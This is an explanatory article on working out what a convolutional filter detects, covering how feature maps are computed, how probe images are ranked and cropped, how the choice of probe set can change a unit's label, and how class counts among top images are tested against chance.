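# Inferring what a convolutional filter detects from the images and classes that most excite it

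## What a convolutional filter computes, and why its weights do not explain it

A convolutional neural network is a program that learns to recognise patterns in images from labelled examples. It is most often used to classify images, taking in a picture and returning a probability for each class on a fixed list, such as "pomeranian" or "tennis ball". The network detects patterns with filters, which are small blocks of numbers called weights. It has hundreds or thousands of filters, arranged in layers. Its designers choose the number and size of the filters in each layer, but a training algorithm sets the weights, adjusting them over a large set of labelled images until the network's outputs come close to the labels. A filter in the fourth layer may therefore come to detect dog faces without anyone having chosen that, and nothing labels it as a dog-face detector.

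One way to find out what a filter detects is to collect the images that excite it most and count the classes they belong to. People use this indirect method because of what a filter computes, even though anyone with a copy of the network can print out all its weights.

### From pixels to a feature map

Take a greyscale image four pixels high and six wide, with a bright block (1) on a dark ground (0), and a filter three pixels square:

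```
image              filter
0 0 1 1 1 0        -1  0  1
0 0 1 1 1 0        -1  0  1
0 0 1 1 1 0        -1  0  1
0 0 0 0 0 0
```

Lay the filter over the top left corner of the image, multiply each weight by the pixel beneath it, and add up the nine products. The left column of the filter covers dark pixels and contributes nothing. The middle column has zero weights. The right column covers three bright pixels, so the sum is 3. Now slide the filter one pixel to the right and do the same again, and so on across the image and then one row down. The filter fits in eight positions, which gives eight sums. The last step is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero:

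```
sums               after the ReLU
3 3 0 -3           3 3 0 0
2 2 0 -2           2 2 0 0
```

The grid on the right is the filter's feature map for this image. It has high values where the image changes from dark to bright, going left to right, and zeros elsewhere. At the right-hand edge of the block, where bright changes to dark, the sum was −3, which the ReLU set to zero. To detect that edge as well, a network must have another filter with the signs reversed.

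Real filters differ from this one in two respects. They add a constant, the bias, to each sum, and they usually read several input grids at once. A colour image consists of three grids (red, green and blue), and the filter has a separate set of weights for each. In symbols, the value of the feature map at position (x, y) is

$$f(x,y)=\max\Big(0,\; b+\sum_{c}\sum_{i,j} w_{i,j,c}\;a_c(x+i,\,y+j)\Big)$$

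where a_c is the input grid number c (a "channel"), the w are the weights and b is the bias. The weights stay the same at every position, so one filter looks for one pattern everywhere in the image.

*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) examines a network typical of its time. Its first layer has 96 filters, each seven pixels square over three colour grids, so each has 147 weights. The filters move across the image two pixels at a time (a "stride" of two). After the ReLU, max pooling shrinks the resulting grids by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, which leaves 96 grids of 55 by 55 values. The second layer's filters take these grids as input, just as the first layer's filters took red, green and blue. The pattern repeats up to the fifth layer. The layers after that have no sliding filters and combine everything into the class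 probabilities.

### Receptive fields and the middle of the network

Each value in a feature map depends on a limited region of the original image, its receptive field. In the first layer this region is as large as the filter. Further up it grows, because each value draws on a patch of values that each drew on a patch of their own. For a network with a single path from input to output, *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) derives the width as

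$$r = 1+\sum_{l=1}^{L}(k_l-1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1}s_i$$

where k_l is the width of the filter or pooling window at step l and s_i is the stride at step i. In Zeiler and Fergus's network the first filter sees 7 pixels. Pooling over windows three wide adds 2 × 2 = 4, for 11. A filter three wide on top of that would add 2 × 4 = 8, for 19. The strides multiply, so growth is fast: in the network that Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013), in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, used, a value at the end of the fifth layer has a receptive field 195 pixels wide in an image of 227. That is the theoretical limit, and the part with real influence is a good deal smaller, as Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, showed.

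Filters in later layers cover more of the image and respond to more elaborate patterns. Zeiler and Fergus found corners and combinations of edge and colour in their second layer, textures such as mesh in the third, dog faces and birds' legs in the fourth, and whole objects such as keyboards, in varying poses, in the fifth. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) measured the same progression in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*. They showed online workers the 60 images that most excited a unit, asked them to name the common theme, and had them assign it to one of six groups, from simple elements and colours to entire scenes. Early layers had more units for colours and simple elements, and later layers had more for objects and scenes. The count includes only units whose theme fitted more than 75% of their images, about 60% of each layer, so it leaves out the filters that people found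 hardest to name.

The progression is only a fairly loose tendency, so depth alone is a poor guide to what a particular filter does. For example, one of the units that Girshick and colleagues displayed from the last convolutional layer of their network detects red blobs.

"Mid-level" filters lie between the first layer and the layers tied to the output classes. Viewing a first-layer filter's weights as a picture shows what it detects, and each final output is labeled with a class name, but a mid-level filter has neither a readable picture nor a label.

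### Why the weights are hard to read

The weights of a first-layer filter form a picture of what it detects. Displayed as red, green and blue values, they mostly show edges at various angles and pairs of contrasting colours. ml4a's teaching guide *Visualizing weights and activations* explains that this works because the sum is larger when a patch of the image matches the filter more closely. The small filter above, for example, has a negative column on the left and a positive column on the right, so we can see that it responds most strongly to patches that are dark on the left and bright on the right.

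In the fourth layer, the same nine weights would multiply the values of a third-layer feature map instead of brightness, so what they detect would depend on what that map represents. If the map marks fur, the filter detects fur on the right with none on the left, but the same weights would detect that arrangement of wheels if the map marked wheels. Interpreting the fourth layer's weights therefore requires understanding the third layer, which in turn requires understanding the second.

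Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing Weights*, treat this as the first of three obstacles. Every weight is visible, but it is hard to work out what the numbers it connects represent. Another obstacle is the number of weights. In AlexNet, the 2012 network whose design many of these studies borrowed, the third layer produces 384 feature maps. A filter three wide that takes all of them as input has 3 × 3 × 384 = 3,456 weights, in 384 separate grids. Voss and colleagues generally look at the largest weights and ignore the many small ones, and they say they do not know how much of the explanation this leaves out.

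Their remaining obstacle concerns effects that pass through more than one layer. Multiplying the weights of successive layers together to trace a mid-level filter back to the pixels can give the wrong answer, because it ignores the ReLU between layers. Suppose that L and R are the brightness to the left and right of some point, that one filter computes ReLU(R − L), that another computes ReLU(L − R), and that a filter in the next layer adds the two. With L = 0 and R = 1, this last filter gets 1 + 0 = 1, and with the sides swapped it gets 0 + 1 = 1, so it detects a boundary whichever side is bright. Multiplying the weights without the ReLU gives (R − L) + (L − R) = 0, which wrongly implies that the filter responds to nothing. Voss and colleagues describe a real case in InceptionV1, an image classifier that researchers have studied filter by filter. Some of its filters detect the border between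 fine detail and smooth background in either direction, and the multiplied weights cancel in the same way.

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) argue in *Zoom In* that individual weights do become meaningful once one knows which features they connect. For example, InceptionV1 contains filters that detect curves at a particular angle. The weights that link one of these to a simpler curve detector in an earlier layer form a five-by-five grid, and the strong positive ones lie along the shape of the curve. A reader can interpret that grid only after learning that the earlier filter detects curves. Even that knowledge may not be enough, because some filters are polysemantic, meaning they respond to two or more unrelated things. Olah and colleagues point out that if a filter with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single connection between them stands for 25 connections. *Characterizing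 interference weights in a tiny language model* describes the same obstacle to reading the weights of networks that process text.

So the weights are evidence, and for some filters very good evidence, but they are most useful late in an investigation. The first idea of what a filter detects has to come from another source.

### Where the method came from

Neuroscientists faced a harder version of the problem because they could not see the weights at all. Instead, they put an electrode beside a single cell in an animal's brain, showed the animal things, and recorded what made the cell fire. Hubel and Wiesel (1962) studied 303 cells this way in *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*. The term "receptive field" comes from this tradition, and Hubel and Wiesel defined it as the region of the retina, or of the visual field, over which one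 can influence a cell's firing.

Hubel and Wiesel classed 233 of the cells as "simple". By shining small spots of light, they could map which parts of such a cell's receptive field excited it and which inhibited it, and they could usually use the map to predict its response to other shapes. The other 70 cells were "complex", and their responses could not be predicted from a map of spots. One did not respond to round spots of any size. After trying many shapes, Hubel and Wiesel found that it responded to a horizontal slit of light almost anywhere in its receptive field. A simple cell roughly resembles a first-layer filter, whose map of positive and negative weights predicts its behaviour, while a complex cell is more like a mid-level filter, because we can learn what it detects only by finding a stimulus that affects it.

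Luck mattered a good deal in this kind of work. *The life of the cortical column*, a history of the research, recounts how in 1958 the two men had spent hours recording from one cell when they slid a black dot into their projecting instrument and the cell "went off like a machine gun". In the early 1970s, Gross, Rocha-Miranda and Bender studied a region further along the monkey's visual pathway, where the receptive fields were very large (*Visual Properties of Neurons in Inferotemporal Cortex of the Macaque*). They added irregular and highly complex stimuli as they learned which stimuli the cells responded to. Desimone, Albright and colleagues (1984) made the search systematic (*Stimulus-selective properties of inferior temporal neurons in the macaque*). They tested each cell with edges, bars, and models of flowers, snakes, hands and faces, and when a cell responded to something, they tried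 to isolate the feature responsible.

The worst limitation of these experiments is that a cell stays on the electrode for a few hours at most, but a filter in an artificial network can process any number of images. Girshick and colleagues ran about 10 million image regions through their network, sorted them by how strongly they excited one chosen unit, removed overlapping near-duplicates, and displayed the top 16. They did not average these regions, because an average would have hidden cases where a unit responds to several different things. One of their units fired on both dog faces and arrays of dots. In the same month, Zeiler and Fergus published the nine strongest responses for a random selection of feature maps in each layer. Beside each image patch they put a reconstruction of the structures in it that had excited the filter. These structures were sometimes in the background rather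 than in the object in front.

### The procedure, and two meanings of "function"

Both of those displays leave the interpretation to the viewer's eye. Where the images have class labels, one can go further and count. The full procedure has four steps:

1. Rank. Run a labelled set of images (the probe set) through the network, reduce the filter's feature map for each image to a single number, and sort the images by that number.
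2. Count. Take the images at the top of the list and tally their classes.
3. Hypothesise. Propose a feature that would account for the tally. If most of the top images are dogs of various breeds, the filter may detect dogs, or snouts, or fur, or the lawns on which people photograph dogs.
4. Test. Find or make images that separate these possibilities, and see which of them excite the filter.

The final answer describes what excites the filter. People often call this the filter's function, but that word can also mean what the rest of the network does with the filter's output. Neuroscience and computer vision have a pair of terms for the two sides. Le and Borji (2017), in *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons*, distinguish a unit's receptive field from its projective field, the later units that its output reaches. Olah and colleagues likewise distinguish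 how the network builds a feature from how it uses one. For their curve detectors, the use matches what excites them, since the later filters that draw on them detect circles, spirals and other curved things.

A filter's strong response to an image does not show that the network relies on that filter to classify the image. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across a photograph of a car and recorded, at each position, the probability the network gave to the correct class and the activity of the fifth-layer feature map that had responded most strongly to the photograph. That feature map responded to the text on the car, but the class probability fell furthest when the square covered the wheel. In another photograph, the strongest feature map responded to people's faces, while the probability of the correct class depended on the dog. These are single images, and they do not prove that the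 network ignores the text filter when it classifies cars. Testing that would require silencing the filter and seeing what the network then gets wrong.

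## Ranking a set of images by how strongly they excite the filter

Ranking takes a few dozen lines of code. In full, the steps are:

1. Choose the probe set.
2. Prepare each image as in training, with the same size and the same scaling of the colour values.
3. Run the images through the network with its weights fixed, and record the filter's feature map for each one.
4. Reduce each feature map to a single number, the activation score.
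5. Sort the images by score, highest first.
6. Keep the first k images (the top-k images) and, for each, the position of the highest value in its feature map.
7. Cut the receptive field of that position out of the image.

The script *top_n_script.py* (Fu, 2022) carries out the first six steps for every convolutional filter in ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier. It sets k to 100 and uses a probe set of 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection whose standard version has 1,000 classes.

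As a comment in the code notes, the network needs to be in evaluation mode, which is easy to forget. ResNet-18 contains batch normalisation, a step that rescales a layer's values. In training mode, this step uses the average and spread of the current batch, so an image's score would depend on the other images in the batch. In evaluation mode, it uses fixed averages stored during training, so each image gets the same score whichever images are processed with it. Careless preparation in step 2 also makes scores unreliable. If a network was trained on colour values centred on zero, its scores will mean little when it is given raw values from 0 to 255.

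### Maximum, mean or quantile

Step 4 discards almost everything in the feature map, and what it keeps decides the order. The two usual scores for a map of H by W values are

$$s_{\max}=\max_{x,y} f(x,y),\qquad s_{\text{mean}}=\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{x,y} f(x,y)$$

Take a map of four by four cells. Image A has one cell at 9 and the rest at 0. Image B has every cell at 2. By the maximum, A wins by 9 to 2. By the mean, A scores 9/16 = 0.56 and B scores 2, so the order reverses. A high quantile, such as the 90th percentile (the value that nine-tenths of the cells do not exceed), is a compromise between the two. Add an image C with four cells at 6 and the rest at 0, and each score puts a different image first:

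| Image | Maximum | Mean | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: one cell at 9 | **9** | 0.56 | 0 |
| B: every cell at 2 | 2 | **2** | 2 |
| C: four cells at 6 | 6 | 1.5 | **6** |

The maximum suits a filter for a small part, such as an eye or a wheel hub, which fills only a cell or two. The mean works worse for such filters on real maps, which are larger than this one. On a map of 13 by 13 cells, a single cell at 9 with zeros elsewhere gives a mean of 0.05, so an image with a response of 0.1 everywhere would rank higher. The mean suits a filter for a texture or surface, such as grass or fur, that can cover the whole frame. For these filters, the maximum would rank a small patch of fur as high as a full coat, and a single outlier cell could put an image at the top of the ranking. The 90th percentile requires a response over about a tenth of the map, so it ignores single outliers but also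 misses small parts.

Because we don't know in advance whether an unexplained filter detects a part or a texture, it makes sense to rank the images by both the maximum and the mean of the feature map. The second score takes very little extra computation once the feature maps exist. The choice between them hardly matters if they give much the same top images, and any disagreement is a clue to how much of the image the feature occupies.

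Published methods differ in how they reduce a filter's map to a single number, as Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) note in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*. Fu uses the maximum. Oikarinen and Weng (2022) use the mean in *CLIP-Dissect*, but point out that any function from a map to a number would fit their method. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) also averages over positions, as does *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) for filters in the last block of two larger ResNets. A good argument for the mean at that depth is that the final layer of a ResNet takes exactly these averages as input. The argument does not apply to mid-level filters, because the next layer takes their maps as input cell by cell.

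One can also skip the reduction and rank single positions. Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026) do this in *DUNE* to split a polysemantic filter into its separate meanings, and they note that one image can then enter the top k several times. This suits their purpose because different regions of an image may excite the filter for different reasons. But it can distort class counts, since a single picture of a crowded kennel could add ten to the count for "dog". Keeping only the position with the strongest activation in each image avoids this.

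### How many images to keep

*Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity* (Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues, 2017) plots the scores of the 400 highest-ranked images for filters in VGG-M, a network with five convolutional layers. Some filters responded almost as strongly to the 400th image as to the first. For others, the scores dropped steeply after the first few images. If the same number of images were kept for every filter, the lists for these filters would consist mostly of images that excite them only moderately. The paper therefore keeps at most 100 images per filter, and only those that score at least 70% of the filter's highest score. For example, if a filter's best image scores 50, the cut-off is 35, so if its thirteenth image scores 34, only the first twelve are kept.

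The number of top images also has to suit the size of the probe set. Rafegas and colleagues took 100 from about 1.2 million images, or one in 12,000. Fu's 100 were one in 500, a far less extreme selection. The number can also be too large for the number of images in each class. ImageNet's validation set, a popular choice, has 50 images of each class, so if a filter responded only to pomeranians, at least half of its top 100 would be images that barely excite it.

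Near-duplicates also take up places in the ranking. Large photograph collections contain resized copies and several frames from the same session, which score almost alike and so end up side by side. Five frames of one dog add five to the count for its breed but amount to one piece of evidence. With 100 images there are only 4,950 pairs, so it is practical to compare them all, keep the highest-scoring image from each group of near-duplicates, and fill the empty places from further down the list.

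### The bottom of the list

After a ReLU, the lowest-ranked images do not show what suppresses the filter. Every image in which the filter is nowhere active scores exactly 0, and for a selective filter there may be thousands of these. The sorting routine often leaves them in the order of the files on disk, so if the files are in folders by class, the "bottom 100" may all belong to one class for reasons unrelated to the filter. A quantile score produces even more ties, since image A above scores 0 despite containing the strongest response of the three.

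Fu avoids the ties by reading the sums before the ReLU, where −3 and −30 are still different, and saves the position of the lowest value in each image as well as the highest. The bottom list then shows the patches to which the filter's weights give the most negative sums. But the ReLU turns both −3 and −30 into 0, so the difference between them has no effect on the rest of the network. In ResNet-18, batch normalisation also multiplies each filter's sums by a learned number before the ReLU, so ranking by the earlier sums reverses the order for any filter whose number is negative.

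For cells in an animal's brain, the bottom of the list can be as informative as the top. Many cells in the visual cortex fire steadily even at rest, so an image can reduce their firing below its usual rate. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026), a study of monkeys, therefore uses a computer model that predicts each cell's response to find both the most and the least activating of 1.2 million ImageNet images. Before ranking, it equalises the overall strength of the images within the cell's receptive field, so that the top images are not simply those with the most contrast. Contrast can also distort rankings for artificial filters. Apart from the bias term, doubling the contrast of a patch doubles the sum in a first-layer filter, so a high-contrast patch can outrank one that matches the filter better.

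### From a position to a crop

Much of a photograph in the top 100 lies outside the region that produced the filter's maximum activation, and the position of that maximum can be used to crop the photograph to that region. Suppose a fourth-layer filter in a network of AlexNet's design has its maximum at position 87, counting along the rows from zero. The map is 13 cells wide and 87 = 6 × 13 + 9, so the maximum is in row 6, column 9. Each step across the map moves 16 pixels across the image (the strides of 4, 2 and 2 multiplied together), and the first cell is centred on pixel 17. The centre of the crop is therefore at 17 + 9 × 16 = 161 pixels across and 17 + 6 × 16 = 113 down. The theoretical receptive field is 131 pixels wide, so the crop runs horizontally from pixel 96 to pixel 226, the right-hand edge of a 227-pixel image.

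One column further to the right, the receptive field would extend past the edge of the image. The network fills the missing area with zeros, which creates an artificial border that can excite or dampen a filter. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) avoided the edges for this reason when they sampled positions from InceptionV1 for *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*. If a filter's maxima all lie along the edge of the image, the artificial border is the likely cause.

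A crop of the theoretical size still includes more of the image than the unit depends on. Zhou and colleagues measured how much of it matters in two networks of the same design, one trained to classify objects on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs and the other to classify scenes, such as bedrooms and streets, on 2.4 million photographs of places. For a given unit, they took the images that excited it most and made about 5,000 copies of each, covering a different spot in each copy with a random patch 11 pixels square. The patch moved in steps of three pixels. They ran all the copies through the network and recorded how much the unit's response differed from its response to the intact image. The unit depended on the spots where the patch made a large difference. They then centred each image's map of differences on its maximum and averaged the maps over the top images.

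The measured widths, in pixels, fall further below the theoretical ones at each stage of the network ("conv" marks a convolutional layer and "pool" the max pooling after one):

| Stage | Theory | Scene network | Object network |
|---|---|---|---|
| pool1 | 19 | 17.8 | 17.9 |
| pool2 | 67 | 37.4 | 36.7 |
| conv3 | 99 | 52.1 | 51.1 |
| conv4 | 131 | 60.0 | 60.4 |
| pool5 | 195 | 72.0 | 70.3 |

At conv4 the region that matters has about a fifth of the area of the theoretical square. At pool5 the theoretical crop covers three-quarters of the image, so it would include both the dog and most of the lawn, while a 70-pixel crop covers about a tenth. These sizes are averages, with a spread of about 20 pixels at pool5, so a standard crop will cut off part of the feature for some units. The method may also underestimate the region's size. If either of two eyes is enough to excite a unit, covering one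 changes little, so neither appears important.

Cropping also aligns the patches so that they can be averaged. Rafegas and colleagues average each filter's crops, giving more weight to stronger responses. The average shows a recognisable shape when the crops are similar and a blur when they differ. Small crops can be hard to recognise, so it is best to keep the full image beside each one. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) shows the top 20 images whole, with heatmaps marking where the unit responded.

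### Choosing the probe set

The top images can only come from the set being ranked. The most obvious choice is the training set, which is large (ImageNet has over a thousand images per class) and contains the images the filter learned from. Carter and colleagues sampled from it because they wanted to know what the network had learned to recognise, and found that 100,000 samples often worked as well as a million. But training adjusted the weights to these same images, so a strong response may reflect a memorised image. Images held back from training avoid this problem, though the set is smaller. A theme that runs through the top training images but is absent from the top held-out ones is suspect.

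A ranking meant to show what excites a filter should include all the images, even those the network misclassifies. Some people keep only the correctly classified images, which biases the ranking. The object network that Zhou and colleagues studied got 57.4% of test images right on its first guess and the scene network 50.0%, so this rule would discard about half the images, with the largest losses in the classes with the most errors. The discarded images can also be very good evidence. If a filter for pointed ears fires on a husky that the network calls a wolf, the filter has still correctly detected pointed ears.

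Both choices matter less than the kind of picture in the set. Zhou and colleagues mixed about 100,000 object photographs from ImageNet with 108,000 photographs of scenes and ran them through an object network and a scene network. For each layer, they ranked the images by the layer's average activation, so the results describe whole layers, not single filters. At pool2, ImageNet supplied 55 of the top 100 images for the object network and 47 for the scene network, close to its share of the mixture. The networks diverged from conv4 onwards. At fc7, a late layer without sliding filters, ImageNet supplied 78 of the top 100 for the object network but only 24 for the scene network. Someone who studied the scene network with ImageNet alone would have missed 76 of the 100 images that most excite that layer, and could not have detected the omission from the resulting list.

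Oikarinen and Weng's results show that leaving the right pictures out of the probe set makes the answers less accurate, while a few extra pictures of another kind do little harm. Their method names a unit automatically by comparing the images that excite it with a list of words. They tested it on the final layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, where each unit's correct name is known because it is the name of a class. They scored how close the proposed names were in meaning to the correct ones, with 1 for a perfect match. The average was 0.53 with ImageNet's validation images as the probe set. It fell to 0.37 with CIFAR-100, a collection of tiny pictures in 100 classes, although both sets hold 50,000 images and the word list was the same. With Broden, a collection with detailed labels for objects, parts and textures, it was 0.39. Adding Broden to the ImageNet images made no real difference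 (0.52).

### When a different set gives a different answer

A poor probe set is hard to detect because the lists it produces can still make excellent sense. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They ranked sentences by how strongly each excited a given neuron in the last layer of BERT, a network that processes text. For neuron 221, the top sentences from a set of questions on the website Quora asked about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from a set of Wikipedia passages were about historical events and began with a date. Those from a collection of novels described characters taking out documents, business cards and walkie-talkies. Any one of these lists would have supported a confident label for the neuron, but each label would have been different.

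Other neurons behaved like neuron 221. Bolukbasi and colleagues had two people look for a common pattern in each set of ten top sentences, for 25 randomly chosen neurons. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets, compared with 14% of sets of ten random sentences. Each neuron showed an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections of text. Most worryingly, both people also found a pattern in 82% of the sets for a control that used random mixtures of neurons, which there was no particular reason to expect to mean anything. A clear theme among the top examples is therefore weak evidence that a neuron represents that theme.

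Bolukbasi and colleagues offer several explanations for the illusion. The four collections occupy regions of BERT's activation space that are separate enough for a simple classifier to tell from the activations which collection a sentence came from. Within each region, sentences with similar content lie close together, so the furthest points in almost any direction are likely to be neighbours with something in common. A few unusual sentences also turn up repeatedly. In the Quora set, the 1% of sentences furthest from the rest filled 48% of the top places, but the illusion survived when the researchers removed them. The readers also contributed, since some found patterns far more readily than others.

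The sample is small and the study concerns text, but its closing pages suggest looking for the same illusion in images. The closest thing to a direct test came a year later, in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2022). Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues took a ResNet-18 trained to classify scenes and labelled 123 of its units twice with the same automatic method, which picks the label whose area in the images best overlaps the area where the unit is active. One run used ADE20k (19,733 labelled pictures) and the other used Pascal (10,103). The two runs gave very different labels to 60 of the 123 units. For example, unit 239 was labelled a pool-table detector using ADE20k and a horse detector using Pascal, while unit 384 changed from washing machine to bicycle.

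Ramaswamy and colleagues checked whether some of these units might be polysemantic and deserve both labels. The label from one set usually scored below the method's normal threshold on the other, which is evidence against two firm meanings. They suspect that the labels differ because of the make-up of the sets. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of the Pascal images and 0.5% of the ADE20k ones. Some labels did match or were related. Unit 386 was labelled as a bus on both sets, and unit 435 was labelled as a runway on one and an aeroplane on the other, which suggests a real feature described in two ways.

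Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probe set that resembles the training data, while Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend several different sets. These recommendations are reasonably compatible, since a matched set shows what excites the filter on the kind of images it was trained on, and a different set tests the resulting label. A label that holds up on both is much safer than one tested only on ImageNet.

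Yan and colleagues have since studied a narrower version of the problem, which is how much a label depends on the images that happen to be sampled for one probe set. They build 100 new sets by drawing images at random from the original, with repeats allowed, label the unit on each set, and report the smallest group of labels that accounts for at least 95 of the runs. On a ResNet-50, the overlap method that Ramaswamy and colleagues used gave more stable labels than Oikarinen and Weng's, perhaps because it considers where in the image the unit responds. A reliable label needs this stability, but stability isn't enough to make a label reliable. Anything missing from the original set is also missing from every resampled set, so unit 239 could be labelled a horse detector in all 100 runs on Pascal.

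Their analysis also shows how many images a rare feature needs. The error in an estimated proportion stays, with probability 1 − δ, below

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where n is the number of images that the proportion is based on. Take a probe set of 10,000 images, a feature present in one image in a thousand, and a cut-off that keeps the top 5%. The share of top images that show the feature rests on 500 images, and at 95% confidence the error is at most 0.06. The share of images with the feature that reach the top rests on just 10, and the error can be as large as 0.43. Ten thousand images are thus plenty for describing the top of the list, but nowhere near enough to say whether the filter responds to the feature reliably, and the only remedy is to find more pictures that contain it.

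## Counting the classes among the top images

Once the images are ranked, counting the labels of the top k takes one line of code. Judging whether a count is high is harder, because it depends on how common each class is in the probe set, how many classes there are, and how large k is.

### A worked example

CIFAR-10 is a collection of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten classes. Its test set contains 10,000 of them, 1,000 per class, and makes a convenient probe set. In this invented example, we rank the test set by one mid-level filter's activation score and keep the top 100 images:

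| Class | Images in top 100 | Top-k share | Base rate | Enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| automobile | 41 | 0.41 | 0.10 | 4.1 |
| truck | 37 | 0.37 | 0.10 | 3.7 |
| ship | 9 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.9 |
| airplane | 8 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.8 |
| horse | 2 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.2 |
| dog, cat, frog | 1 each | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.1 |
| bird, deer | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |

The top-k share is the fraction of the top-k images that belong to a class. The base rate is the fraction of the whole probe set that belongs to it. Enrichment is the first divided by the second:

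$$E_c=\frac{n_c/k}{m_c/m}$$

where n_c is the number of images of class c in the top k, and m_c is the number in the whole probe set of m images. An enrichment of 1 means that the class is exactly as common at the top of the list as everywhere else. When all classes are the same size, as here, enrichment puts them in the same order as the raw counts. It matters more with sets such as ImageNet's training images, where the classes range from 732 to 1,300 images, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organisers' account of the competition built on that collection.

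The natural comparison is with a filter that ignores class altogether. Its top 100 would be like a random draw from the test set, with an average of 10 images per class and a standard deviation (the typical distance from that average) of

$$\sigma=\sqrt{k\,p\,(1-p)\,\frac{m-k}{m-1}}=\sqrt{100\times0.1\times0.9\times\frac{9900}{9999}}\approx 3$$

where p is the base rate. The largest of the ten classes in such a draw would usually have about 15 images. The 41 automobiles are more than ten standard deviations above the average, so chance is not a serious explanation.

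The difference between 41 automobiles and 37 trucks, however, is too small to justify calling this an automobile filter. If the filter responded equally to both classes, and each of the 78 images were independently equally likely to show either one, the two counts would typically differ by about 9.

The counts for ship and airplane, 9 and 8, are probably not due to chance, even though each is close to the 10 that chance would give. Automobiles and trucks take up 78 of the 100 places, leaving 22 for the other eight classes. If the filter treated those eight alike, each would get 2.75 places on average, and ship and airplane each have about three times that. Something in ships and airplanes seems to excite the filter too, though rarely as strongly as whatever automobiles and trucks contain.

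This rules out only the claim that the filter's responses are unrelated to class. It doesn't show that the filter detects automobiles, vehicles, or any other kind of object. Photographs of different classes also differ in colour, background and framing, so a filter that doesn't respond to objects at all can still produce a lopsided tally. For example, a filter that responded only to large areas of blue would probably have far more ships and airplanes among its top images than chance would predict. Most filters in the middle of a trained network are likely to pass such an easy test, so the calculation is more useful for discarding patterns that a random list would also contain.

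It is often convenient to have one number for how concentrated the tally is, and a common choice is the Shannon entropy:

$$H=-\sum_c p_c\log_2 p_c$$

where p_c is now the top-k share of class c. The entropy is 0 bits if all the images belong to one class and log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits if they are spread evenly over ten. In the example it is 1.97 bits. Raising 2 to this power gives 3.9, the "effective" number of classes: the list is about as concentrated as one divided evenly among four. The entropy has nothing to do with which classes these are. With 37 frogs in place of the trucks it would still be 1.97 bits, although automobiles and frogs together would suggest a polysemantic filter and automobiles and trucks do not.

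### With a thousand classes

The same arithmetic gives very different thresholds on ImageNet's validation set, which has 1,000 classes of 50 images. A random top 100 holds an average of 0.1 images per class. The number from any one class closely follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare events:

$$P(n_c=j)=\frac{e^{-0.1}\,0.1^{\,j}}{j!}$$

Adding up the probabilities for each threshold and multiplying by 1,000 gives the number of classes that would reach it by chance:

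| Images of one class in a random top 100 | Expected number of classes |
|---|---|
| 1 or more | 95 |
| 2 or more | 4.7 |
| 3 or more | 0.15 |
| 4 or more | 0.004 |

Two images of the same breed or the same tool are not evidence that a filter detects that class, since a random list would contain four or five such pairs. Three are worth checking, and four would occur in only about one random list in 260. But people rarely examine just one filter. In a layer of 512 filters whose responses were unrelated to class, about two lists would contain four images of some class, so the threshold should be five when searching a whole layer for interesting filters. The calculation also assumes that the list has no near-duplicates.

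Enrichment can be misleading with this many classes. A class with a single image in the top 100 has a share of 0.01 and a base rate of 0.001, so its enrichment is 10. That is more than twice the figure for automobiles in the CIFAR-10 example, yet about 95 classes would have an enrichment of at least 10 in a random list of 100 images. Enrichment should therefore be reported with the raw count.

The classes are also so small that none can make up more than half of a top 100. The entropy is therefore at least 1 bit, which it reaches when two classes supply half the images each. A random list has an entropy of about 6.5 bits, compared with 3.3 for CIFAR-10. Shares, enrichments and entropies can be compared between filters only if the probe set and k are the same. Ranking the training images removes the limit on shares, since even the smallest class has more than 700 images, but memorised images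 then become a concern again.

### Grouping classes into superclasses

A tally of individual classes can miss an obvious pattern. Suppose that 60 of the top 100 images show dogs and that the filter responds equally to every breed. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* lists 120 dog breeds among the 1,000 classes, so the 60 dogs would be spread over about 47 breeds. Roughly 11 breeds would have two or more images, including one or two breeds with three. These counts look only slightly less random than those in the table above. A script that checked each class separately would probably report nothing, although anyone who looked at the pictures would see the dogs at once.

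The remedy is to add up the counts of related classes and compare the total with the group's base rate. The 120 dog breeds make up 12% of the probe set, so a random top 100 contains about 12 dogs, with a standard deviation of 3.2. If a filter's top 100 contains 60 dogs, the enrichment is 5 and the count is nearly 15 standard deviations above chance.

Because of the same base rate, a filter's top images can include many dogs by chance. If a top 100 has 12 dogs and 3 domestic cats, the number of dogs is exactly what chance would give. ImageNet has only five classes of domestic cat, with a combined base rate of 0.005, so the three cats have an enrichment of 6. Three images are weak evidence, but they are better evidence for cats than the 12 are for dogs. *Bugs in the Data* (2022), a study of the collection's wildlife pictures, counts 398 animal classes, so a random list is about 40% animals.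 It counts 57 classes of bird, so five or six birds in a top 100 are unremarkable.

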